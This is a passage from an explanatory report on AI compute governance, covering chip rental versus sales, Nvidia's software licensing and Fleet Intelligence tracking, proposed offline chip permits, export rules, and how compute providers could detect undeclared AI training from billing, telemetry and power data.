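Rental remains the larger business for now. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said its cloud platform brought in the vast majority of the division's $30.7 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Ashkenazi expects to record most of the revenue from existing TPU sales agreements in 2027. A Morgan Stanley analyst cited by IEEE ComSoc estimated TPU sales outside cloud rental that year at up to $84 billion.

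Cerebras has moved from selling hardware towards renting it out. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue from cloud and other services rose 265% from a year earlier to $141.9 million, while its hardware revenue fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Services grew from about 29% of revenue to 67%. Cerebras still delivers machines to customers that worry about data security or national control of their data.

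Cerebras is also putting machines in other companies' buildings. In November 2026, its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said that its hardware would run in Oracle's data centers and that the service should start in summer 2027, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026). Whether Oracle or Cerebras can cut users off will depend on which of them operates the machines.

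Groq and SambaNova, two other US chip designers, also turned to selling access. Groq stopped offering its chips as an ordinary hardware product in 2024 and concentrated on GroqCloud, where developers pay by the token for answers from open-weight models. In December 2025 it licensed its technology to Nvidia and its founder moved there, but Groq kept GroqCloud. SambaNova sells similar access through SambaCloud and also supplies complete racks to customers that want to run them. A cloud service lets a small chip maker reach the many customers who will send requests to a familiar model running on its chips but won't rewrite their software to buy unfamiliar hardware.

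Nvidia has mostly withdrawn from renting chips to others. It launched DGX Cloud in 2023 and marketed it to customers for training, fine-tuning and running their models. In September 2025, Gardizy's *Nvidia Steps Back From Cloud Effort to Compete with AWS* reported, citing one insider, that Nvidia was making less effort to attract businesses and would use the service mainly for its own work. The executive in charge replied that the external strategy had not changed, according to Zhitong's *NVIDIA is reported to internalize DGX Cloud* (2025). Nvidia then moved the business into its engineering group in a December reorganisation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly backs away from its effort*.

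Nvidia now calls DGX Cloud its ["internal cloud environment"] and uses it to develop models and test new systems, which largely settles the dispute. DGX Cloud runs on other cloud companies' infrastructure, so Nvidia is often renting computing power there rather than providing it. Outside customers can use Lepton, a service that directs their work to Nvidia's partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia steps back from DGX Cloud*. This arrangement lets Nvidia avoid competing with the cloud companies that buy its chips, but Nvidia gives up the operator's ability to see and stop what customers do.

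### Is control moving from buyers to vendors?

The argument that control is moving to providers rests on smaller customers. A hospital that moves from its own servers to a training service gives up control of the operating system, the scheduling and perhaps the model weights, and has little say over price or priority. BCG says that when capacity ran short, AI companies imposed rate limits and delays on subscribers who were still paying the same price. Many have since begun to charge by use. Data centers have vacancy rates of about 1%, and customers have committed to roughly 92% of new capacity before it is built, so a dissatisfied customer may have nowhere else to go.

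Chip shortages strengthen the providers too. A&O Shearman explains that a provider can combine many customers' needs into large, predictable orders, which makes it a more attractive buyer for chip makers than any of those customers alone. The five largest owners of computing power also hold a growing share of the world's total, which is consistent with this advantage.

However, growth in rental does not by itself show that anyone has lost control, because a start-up that could never have afforded its own cluster gains access by renting one. Cerebras's quarterly services revenue rose by about $103 million in a year, while its hardware revenue fell by about $28 million. Even if every lost hardware sale became a rental, most of the growth in services must have come from elsewhere. A single quarter is also weak evidence, because hardware revenue arrives in large, irregular amounts.

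Google and Nvidia provide evidence against the claim. Google is selling chips it previously only rented out, and Nvidia no longer seeks to run a cloud for others. Customers may also find it easier to switch. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that Google's software lets customers move work between GPUs and TPUs. However, this is Google's claim about its own product, and BCG points out that specialised chips and fine-tuned models still make switching expensive.

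The largest customers can also reduce their dependence by designing chips themselves. Google did so with the TPU. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also have their own designs, and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would develop one with the chip company Broadcom. These companies still rely on outside factories, and most continue to buy from Nvidia, but a credible alternative helps them bargain over price and supply.

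Large customers can dictate terms even when they rent. BCG reports that they negotiate prices privately and that a provider's contracts often depend on only one or two customers. Cerebras is an extreme case, with about 86% of its 2025 revenue coming from G42 and an Abu Dhabi university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*. In January 2026 it announced a deal worth more than $20 billion to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing. The two companies will design future models and hardware together, and OpenAI has lent Cerebras $1 billion. Cerebras has also given customers warrants (rights to buy its shares), which reduced its third-quarter revenue by $36.4 million.

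As the operator, Cerebras could presumably switch off OpenAI's service, but that would endanger most of its future business. The OpenAI deal underpins $26.1 billion of contracted work, about 27 times the revenue Cerebras expects for 2026. A small customer has no comparable protection. OpenAI's bargaining power also has limits. Feldman said in November that Cerebras lacked the capacity to broadly roll out Ultrafast, a faster service that OpenAI had previewed in August.

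## How much control does software give over chips already sold?

Unlike a compute provider, a chip maker that has sold its chips outright can affect them only through software, and only if the buyer installs that software and keeps it running. A buyer who loses one of the software licences that Nvidia sells today may lose a useful product, but the chip still works. Under one proposal, the chip itself would need a permit to work. Nvidia has also begun to require some foreign customers to run software that can show where their chips are.

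### How a licence works on the buyer's own hardware

Nvidia sells two main kinds of licensed software for data-center chips that customers own. Its virtual-GPU (vGPU) software divides one physical chip among several virtual machines. Nvidia AI Enterprise is a broader subscription that covers tested versions of AI programs, tools for running finished models, security fixes and technical support. Its list price in 2025 was about $4,500 per chip per year.

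With vGPU, the customer buys licences and loads them onto a licence server, a program that keeps count of them. The server can run in Nvidia's cloud or in the customer's own building. When a virtual machine starts, its driver (the software through which the operating system uses the chip) requests a licence from the server. If one is free, the server assigns it to that machine, and no other machine can use it until the first returns it. A customer with 100 licences can therefore run up to 100 licensed virtual machines at a time, however many it has set up.

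Each check-out is a lease that lasts one day by default, and the driver renews it in the background. If the licence server breaks down, the virtual machines keep working until their leases expire. A machine that starts without a licence works normally for about 20 minutes. The driver then slows its graphics and may block CUDA programs until the machine gets one.

Nvidia could cut a customer off by refusing to renew its subscription. This would usually take effect only when the paid term ended, because a licence server in the customer's building does not need a constant connection to Nvidia. Nvidia has less control over AI Enterprise when a customer runs it on whole physical servers, where Nvidia relies mainly on the contract and on its control of the online catalogue from which customers download the programs.

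### Losing support, a product or the chip itself

A company whose support contract ends can keep using everything it has installed. But it can no longer call Nvidia's engineers and may stop receiving security fixes, so its position gets worse over months or years.

Losing a software product causes more immediate trouble. A company whose vGPU licences lapse can no longer share its chips among virtual machines in the same way, and may have to rebuild the service it offers. It can still install Nvidia's ordinary driver, which is free, and use each chip whole. Free programs such as PyTorch, which many developers use to train models, run without AI Enterprise. A hospital with few software specialists might need months to switch. A company that trains large models probably runs mostly its own software already and would lose much less.

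Intel came closer to selling the function of the chip itself. Its On Demand programme, introduced with its 2023 server processors, let customers pay to turn on features already built into the processor, including circuits that speed up encryption and data compression. Intel issued a certificate for one particular processor, the customer's software wrote it into the processor's permanent memory, and the feature became available after a restart. A customer who had paid for a one-time activation had nothing to renew, so Intel could not use renewal to pressure them later. The processor's ordinary cores worked with or without a certificate.

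The table includes offline licensing, the proposal for a permit on the chip itself, for comparison.

| What the seller or regulator withholds | What stops | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Support contract | Help from engineers and some updates | The chip and all installed software |
| Nvidia AI Enterprise renewal | The right to use the licensed programs, and new downloads | The chip, with free software |
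| Nvidia vGPU licence | Normal use of a chip shared among virtual machines | The whole chip, with the ordinary driver |
| Intel On Demand activation | A feature the customer has not yet bought | The processor and any features already activated |
| Offline licence (proposed) | All computation on the chip | Nothing useful until a new permit arrives |

### Software keys under the export rules

A subscription gives the US government a point of control after a sale, because the vendor has to keep sending new keys. The December 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, covers both keys that let a customer use software or hardware and keys that renew an existing licence. BIS named chip-design software as one product for which this mattered.

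The resulting section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Transfer of access information and export, reexport, and transfer (in-country)* (2024), requires the same level of authorisation for a key as for the item it opens. An export licence for the item also covers its key. If BIS starts requiring a licence for an item that previously needed none, the vendor needs a licence for every key it sends from then on.

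Suppose a foreign cloud company buys 1,000 chips with a one-year software subscription. Six months later, BIS adds the company to the Entity List, its list of organisations that face special licence requirements. The company still owns the chips and can run them. But Nvidia would need a licence from BIS to send the key for the second year, and without that key the company would lose the subscribed software.

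The rule does not apply to keys that unlock "dormant functionality" in an item. On a plain reading, that exempts an Intel On Demand certificate, since the extra circuits are already in the processor. BIS adds that new or changed features may alter the item's classification. Without this caveat, a chip maker could in principle export a chip slowed to just below the performance limits, then sell a key that restores its full speed.

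The rule gives BIS influence only over buyers who need a new key. A buyer with a perpetual licence does not need one, and neither does a developer whose programs are free.

### A permit for the chip itself

Offline licensing would apply an expiring licence to the whole chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple version that a chip maker could add to existing chips through a firmware update.

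1. The owner sends the regulator the unique ID of each chip, along with any other details the regulator asks for, such as the chip's location and purpose.
2. If the regulator approves, it issues a small file that names the chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). The regulator signs the file with a secret key so that nobody else can forge one.
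3. The chip checks the signature and the ID. It also checks that the serial number is higher than that of any permit it has used before.
4. The chip records the serial number in protected memory and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down while the chip runs.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another permit. If it finds none, it refuses to compute anything.

A permit of this kind runs out with use and has no expiry date. Petrie's example allows 10^15 clock cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the permit would last just under seven days of continuous running.

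The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can get the permit by email and carry it to the machine. The regulator therefore cannot send a command to stop, and can only withhold the next permit and wait for the current one to run out.

Petrie wants a regulator to make the decisions because a chip maker has a conflict of interest. For example, it would get bad publicity for turning customers down. The chip maker could still distribute the approved permits from its own servers.

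The design requires a chip that rejects firmware its maker has not signed, blocks a return to older versions, and has some permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product documents that the H100 has all three features, but it is unclear how much of the protected memory is free.

The amount of memory available for recording used permits affects how quickly a regulator could act. A chip can record them by permanently blowing tiny fuses inside it. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits of this fuse memory may be unused. If each permit took one bit and 100 were free, each permit would have to last at least 18 days to cover five years of continuous use. A regulator that wanted to stop a chip might then have to wait 18 days, or longer if the owner had saved up permits. Restarts make this worse, because in the simple design a chip loses the rest of its current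 permit whenever it powers down.

An attacker might defeat the design by tampering with the meter or disabling the part that halts the chip. Someone who stole the regulator's key could produce unlimited permits, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from more than one regulator. Physical attacks on each chip would be slow and might need expensive equipment, so a flaw that works on thousands of chips at once is more worrying. One faulty firmware release could create such a flaw, since any chip that had not been updated could keep running it.

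Nvidia has made this kind of mistake before. In 2021 it limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit on one of them. Petrie expects offline licensing to be simpler to build than the mining limit, because the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

Petrie estimates that engineers could build a first version of offline licensing in three months and a sturdier one in six, while a more secure version built into new hardware would take two to four years. Getting the firmware update onto chips already sold could be harder, because somebody has to install it, and the holder of a smuggled chip has a strong reason not to. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. That might persuade a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but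 it would have little effect on a smuggler. Offline licensing would therefore be much more effective on new chips, which could leave the factory with the firmware installed.

### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia has taken a milder approach with Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for its data-center chips. The company introduced the service in 2025 and published a technical description on 11 May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

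The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's technical post, the agent collects data on power draw, temperature, utilisation, memory traffic and hardware errors, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The customer sees the results on a dashboard, which can show, for example, that a group of chips is overheating or idle. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

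Nvidia's monitoring agent can read a machine's settings but cannot change them, so Nvidia cannot use it to disable a chip, as Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Customers could also decline to install it at that stage, so Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling.

Fleet Intelligence also offers attestation, a cryptographic check on each chip. The chip measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the result with a certificate stored on the device. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or fail. The checks run daily or whenever the customer requests them. They make it hard for an operator to pass off one chip as another or hide altered firmware.

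The service offers attestation only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For the earlier Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, it offers monitoring without attestation. This is a significant gap for export control because customers have installed large numbers of Hopper chips. Without signed proof from the chip, an operator who controls the server might be able to alter the agent so that it reports chips as present when they are somewhere else.

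### Finding a chip from the delay in its reply

Nvidia's post presents Fleet Intelligence as a tool for running data centers and does not mention export checks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, relaying a Bloomberg report of November 2026, says the service can estimate a chip's location from network delay, but that Nvidia does not automatically receive the location data. Jacobs had written that Nvidia could see when its chips turned up in forbidden regions. If the later report is right, Nvidia would need the customer to share the location data.

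The method rests on the speed of light. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose that a server in a known place sends a question to a chip and gets the answer 10 milliseconds later. The signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. In general:

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

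The chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance calculated from its reply time, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer than it is.

A measurement's usefulness depends on the server's location. If a chip replied to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it would have to be within 1,000 kilometres, which would rule out the Chinese mainland, more than 2,000 kilometres away. The same reply to a server in Bangkok would not rule out the mainland, because southern China begins about 800 kilometres away. A reply within 5 milliseconds would, since the chip would have to be within 500 kilometres of Bangkok. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further, because the chip must be within the maximum distance of every server.

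An operator might try to cheat by having an ordinary computer in Singapore answer for a chip in China. To prevent this, the server can send a fresh random number each time and require the chip to sign it with a key that never leaves the chip. The computer in Singapore would have to forward the number to China and wait for the signature, and the server would detect the extra delay. But the chip has to sign quickly. If signing takes 20 milliseconds and the server cannot separate that from the travel time, the distance limit grows by 2,000 kilometres.

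A location check says nothing about who is using the chip. A company in China can rent a chip that never leaves Malaysia.

### The requirement for foreign neoclouds

Nvidia began to make the service compulsory in late 2026. By early November, according to the same Bloomberg report, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced it would require all non-US neoclouds to use it. Huang was due to appear before Congress that week to answer questions about chip smuggling, including the allegation that the Singapore company Megaspeed had diverted chips to China.

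Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes Nvidia's description of the service as a secure tool that customers can use to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. On this wording, the customer produces the evidence and BIS examines it. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to make sure the chips were still there.

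Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-center chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a small number for this industry, since the campus Firmus is planning in Indonesia would hold up to 170,000 on its own. Because the requirement applies to non-US neoclouds, it also appears to leave out the foreign data centers of American clouds and companies that buy chips for their own use.

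Nvidia gave no timetable for the requirement and did not explain how auditors would check locations, TecnoAndroid reports. It also did not say how it would enforce the rule or what would happen to a company that broke it, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Since the agent cannot disable a chip, Nvidia would have to rely on commercial penalties, such as refusing to supply more chips or withdrawing partner status.

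For companies that want more chips, this pressure may be enough. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). He also worried that the wider new rules would slow down honest customers who had already passed background checks.

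The pressure is weakest on a company that plans to buy once and then disappear. Smugglers would presumably not enrol their chips, but the records could still help to expose them. If a neocloud has bought 5,000 chips and only 4,200 ever report, an auditor knows to ask about the other 800. The records alone would not show whether those chips were in China, in a warehouse or waiting for repair.

### The dispute over kill switches

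Remote shut-off became a public dispute on 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained back doors, meaning hidden ways into a device. The US government had just allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20, which the company had weakened to meet export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had the technology to track its chips and shut them down remotely.

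Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported Nvidia's reply that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". This did not reassure Beijing, and in August Nvidia told suppliers to halt H20 production after the Chinese government warned companies off the chip on security grounds, according to *Trump Lets Nvidia Sell H200 Chips to China for 25% Revenue Cut*, a blog post by Introl, a data-center contractor. Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, so the warning is not good evidence that it had found a back door.

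The case for a shut-off mechanism is that present rules do little about a chip once it has gone missing. With offline licensing, a stolen or smuggled chip would soon stop working, so there would be much less reason to steal one. Regulators could also withhold permits more widely if an AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. Chip makers might gain sales, because the government could allow exports to customers it would otherwise refuse.

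Nvidia's main objection is that any built-in means of disabling a chip gives hackers something to attack, and many hospitals, banks and governments may depend on the same chip. This objection is strongest against a switch that someone can operate over the internet, and weaker against offline licensing, which accepts no stop command. A thief with the regulator's key could create extra permits but could not switch off anyone's machines.

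Offline licensing would still create risks for lawful users. If the regulator's office closed or its systems failed, chips worldwide would stop working as their permits expired. Permits that last for months would reduce this risk, but they would also give smugglers months of use. Foreign buyers would have another reason to object, because the chips they had paid for would work only as long as a regulator, probably an American one, kept renewing their permits. Some might buy from a Chinese supplier instead.

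Location tracking raises a smaller version of the same dispute. Nvidia resisted proposals in Congress to put tracking devices in its hardware and said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Fleet Intelligence does not contradict that statement, because customers install it themselves and can read its code. But the service was optional when Nvidia previewed it, as Converge Digest reported, and it will become mandatory for foreign neoclouds.

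Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require chip makers to track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspected that any had reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. It was still a bill at the start of December 2026. Several lawmakers wanted to attach it and related proposals to the annual defence bill, and Reuters suggested that Huang's testimony could influence whether they went ahead.

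Neither of those duties would involve switching off a chip. If Nvidia learned that 800 chips had reached a prohibited user, it would have to report this, and the government would then have to recover the chips or penalise whoever had allowed the transfer.

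## What can a compute provider see of its customers' work?

A compute provider knows who pays for its chips, how many that customer rents and for how long. It usually also knows how heavily the chips are used, but normally not what they are computing. Governments that want to oversee the largest AI projects would like providers to find out some of this without reading the customer's files.

### Four kinds of data

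Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers already collected most kinds of data a regulator might want.

Providers can see identity and payment data, including names, billing addresses, card details and the IP addresses users log in from. They need this information to collect payment and catch fraud, but customers can falsify much of it. For billing, providers also record the type and number of chips each customer uses and the hours of use. Customers cannot easily alter these records because the provider assigns the machines.

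Technical data describe how the machines behave. Providers routinely measure a server's power draw and its traffic with other servers, both from outside the server, to keep a cluster healthy. Some also collect more detailed readings from inside the server, such as how busy the chip's cores are. An operator that also runs the job queue can gather a great deal. *DeepShare* (2026), a paper on scheduling, used a week of chip readings from a university cluster of 219 GPUs, along with what each job had requested and when each user submitted work.

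Compute providers ordinarily neither keep nor inspect the content of their customers' work, meaning code, data and model weights. According to Heim and colleagues, they access it only with the customer's permission, to keep the cluster running, or when legally compelled. Training-as-a-service is an exception, because the provider has to handle the customer's data to train the model.

Confidential computing hides content more thoroughly by running the customer's program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor that even the machine's administrator cannot read. Nvidia's H100 has one, as do many server processors from Intel and AMD. The provider can still see the bill, the electricity use and the amount of network traffic.

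| Kind of data | Do providers collect it routinely? | Customer's consent | Bare-metal rental | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Yes | Customer agrees on signing up | Visible | Visible |
| Billing | Yes | Part of the contract | Visible | Visible |
| Technical, from outside the server | Yes | Terms of service should cover it | Visible | Visible |
| Technical, from inside the server | Some do | Terms of service should cover it | Hidden unless the customer runs reporting software, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent | Depends on what the chip exposes |
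| Content | No | Necessary, apart from maintenance and legal orders | Hidden in normal operation | Hidden even from administrators |

### What a bill for 10,000 chips proves

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days. Each can perform about 10^15 operations (single additions or multiplications) a second at its peak, and the provider assumes that the customer achieves 40% of this. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is:

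10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 = about 10^25 operations

For comparison, *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days. The same formula gives about 3 × 10^25 operations for that run.

The bill shows only that the customer had 7.2 million chip-hours available, worth about $19 million at the April 2026 rate that BCG gives. The figure of 40% of peak is an assumption. *DeepShare* cites studies of working clusters in which GPUs were busy 25% to 52% of the time, and the average on the university cluster was 19.8%. A busy chip may also run well below its peak, because it often waits for data. If the customer achieved only 20% of peak, the total would be half as large.

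A bill is better evidence of the most a customer could have done than of what it did. Running at full speed for the whole month, the chips would have performed 2.6 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a safe ceiling for any training done on the chips that month is about 5 × 10^25 operations.

Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate theoretical, as opposed to an empirical estimate based on measurements of the machines. Their example shows how loose it can be. They say it would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that the government has since withdrawn. That many chips would perform nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach the threshold.

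A compute provider cannot tell from the bill whether a customer is training a model or serving a finished one, because both use the same chips and produce the same invoice. Serving takes one forward pass through the model's weights for each token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). By a common rule of thumb, 10^25 operations would train a model with 70 billion weights on about 24 trillion tokens, or let the finished model process about 71 trillion. The customer could instead use the same number of operations to run dozens of smaller experiments.

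The kind of cluster a customer requests can suggest what they plan to do with it. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought that a customer asking for tens of thousands of chips with very fast links between them was much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. But a company with a popular model may rent thousands of linked chips to serve it, so a provider also needs technical data to tell training from serving.

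### Providers as a check on AI developers

Heim and colleagues want compute providers to help regulate AI in the way banks help prevent money laundering. Banks identify their customers, keep records, look into odd transactions and sometimes block them. There are far fewer large compute providers than banks, and each serves many AI developers, so a regulator could reach the whole industry through a few companies. Heim and colleagues propose four roles for a provider: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

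A compute provider acting as a securer protects its customers' models and data with guards, locked buildings, up-to-date firmware and barriers between customers. Heim and colleagues judge that these measures work against opportunistic attackers if the customer is also careful, but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers.

Record keeping is highly feasible because providers already do it. The records could help a government follow trends in AI development, link a large cluster to a real company, and find out who built a system that has caused harm.

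Heim and colleagues think a provider can probably confirm who a large customer is and recognise very large training or serving jobs. They also think it is feasible to estimate how much computation the customer used. In 2024, a provider could not check which data went into a model, or whether its developer had run a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code or data.

Enforcement has a similar divide. A provider can easily close an account, but it cannot block a particular model without first finding out which model is running.

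Heim and colleagues sketch how a provider could verify what its customers are doing. The provider would list the few hardware set-ups it offers that could train a leading model. It would run known jobs on each, record how the machines behave, and use the recordings to build an automatic classifier. A customer that wants one of these set-ups would have to prove its identity and declare what it will do. The provider would then compare the declaration with the classifier's result and investigate if they disagree or the result is unclear. Spot checks might be enough for less risky work.

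When Heim and colleagues wrote, the evidence for such classifiers came mostly from small research clusters. One classifier, built from records of more than 3,000 jobs at MIT, told ten model designs apart with 95% accuracy. They warned that a 5% error rate might still be too high if each mistake could send an innocent customer's name to a regulator. The classifier research also didn't test customers who were trying to hide something, but several experiments since then have.

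### Recognising training from outside

During training, chips repeat the same cycle, often thousands of times a day. They compute a step, exchange their results and update the model's weights. This cycle leaves traces in the network, the chips' own readings and the electricity supply.

Jiang and colleagues, some of whom work for Huawei Cloud, built a system to find out why customers' training jobs were running slowly. The provider could see which machines each customer rented but not which jobs ran on them. But the network switches recorded which machines exchanged data, how much and when. Chips working on the same job exchange data only with each other, so the system could group them by job. It then used regular bursts of traffic to tell when each training step ended. Jiang and colleagues report that one minute of records was enough to identify every job and how it divided its work among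 the chips, and that the timing of steps was off by less than 0.3%. The system had been in use since October 2024.

This is strong evidence that a provider can learn a lot without entering a customer's server, since the provider controls the network even in a bare-metal rental. It does not show whether the provider could tell training from serving. The platform was built for training, so the system did not have to distinguish training jobs from other work, and users had no reason to disguise their jobs.

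Rahman and Tajdari tested that distinction with nine readings that Nvidia chips report, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with at most eight chips in a server. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the classifier. The improved classifier caught between 43% and 87% of the training when tested against new disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of it.

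False alarms matter as much as misses, and the classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that wasn't training. Suppose a provider checked 1,000 large customers, ten of whom were training models without saying so. If the same error rates applied to whole customers, it would correctly flag about ten and wrongly flag about 30. The provider could reasonably question a flagged customer, but the flag would be a poor reason to cut off its service. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the provider would then miss more training.

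These results also assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. That assumption is plausible when the provider controls the software beneath the customer's virtual machines. On bare-metal servers, the customer controls the operating system and could report false figures.

A sensor on the power cable avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe to the power cable of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. They separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that the classifier had not been trained on. The brief period when the chip updates a model's weights was especially easy to recognise. When they disguised training in four ways, the classifier detected at least 99% of it in three cases and 48% to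 88% in the fourth. Adding a test for the weight update raised detection in the fourth case to at least 98%. They tested only one chip, so it is not yet clear how well the method works on others.

Checking a particular promise may be easier than looking for training in general. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by an H200 while it was idle or serving a model, then flagged anything that looked different, so the method needs no examples of forbidden work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, whether or not the training was disguised. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

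The monitor's weak point is its first recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. That mistake is obvious, but if the recording includes forbidden work, the monitor can miss training and give no sign that anything is wrong. The test model also had only 168 million weights, about 1/2,400 as many as the Llama model above.

A meter on every chip would be expensive, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter for a whole building could detect training. In large training runs, power rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange results, roughly once a second. A meter that takes two readings a second can follow this cycle. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows, or about three a day.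 Combining a day's readings lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per run and still caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise found. In small tests, that disguise made training need 93% to 267% more computation. However, the power data were simulated, and other equipment with a similar cycle can set off the alarm.

Power is much less useful for measuring how much computation a customer did. A chip uses different amounts of energy for the same number of operations, depending on the numbers it handles and how it is set up. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated from measurements on A100 chips, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, that in the worst case a power record could leave room for hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster. Under the strictest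 conditions they considered, which include re-running the declared work, the room for hidden work fell to 5.9%. If H100s behaved the same way, that would still be about 1.5 × 10^24 operations on the 10,000-chip cluster. A provider that wants to estimate total computation is better off starting with its own billing records.

### Work spread over several providers, or resold

Everything so far assumes that one provider runs the whole job in its data centers and knows whose job it is. If a customer divides the 10^25 operations equally among four providers, each sees only 2.5 × 10^24 and may think it has a medium-sized customer. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate both how much computation a customer uses in total and how fast, to keep their records in a common format, and to share some of them without exposing trade secrets.

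Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist that splitting a training run across providers is detectable, but only if each provider can reliably recognise training on its own machines. Someone would also have to combine the providers' findings. Providers compete for the same customers and may not want to show each other their orders, so a regulator or a trusted third party would probably have to do this.

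Resale separates users' names from the technical data about their work. Suppose a cloud company rents 5,000 chips from a data-center operator and sublets them to ten start-ups. The operator can measure the power and traffic, but its invoice names only the cloud company. The cloud company knows the start-ups but may not receive the operator's measurements. Neither can connect a suspicious job to a user without help from the other. US officials had this problem in mind in 2024, when they proposed requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers too.

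Even with perfect cooperation, compute providers would still have to decide what to look for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and serving may stop being useful. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good attempts, and most of that work resembles serving. They can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. A classifier could therefore be correct in detecting no conventional training while a model was becoming more capable.

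### Privacy, trade secrets and what to report

AI companies have good reasons to dislike this kind of scrutiny. The size of a cluster and the start date of a training run can show a rival what to expect from a company's next model. Some providers are rivals themselves. Google, for example, rents chips to developers whose models compete with its own.

Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings contain no code, data or weights, as they stress, but measurements can reveal more than the people collecting them intended. Gargiulo and Kulp point to earlier research in which signals such as magnetic fields and power draw revealed a model's design and even its weights. Readings taken once a second carry much less information than those from a probe that samples ten million times a second, so a regulator that cares about privacy should ask for the least frequent and least detailed data that will answer its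 question.

Foreign customers also worry that the provider's government will see their data. Heim and colleagues note that a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help with state intelligence work, and that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Customers who fear this can move their business to a country with fewer rules, where nobody oversees them.

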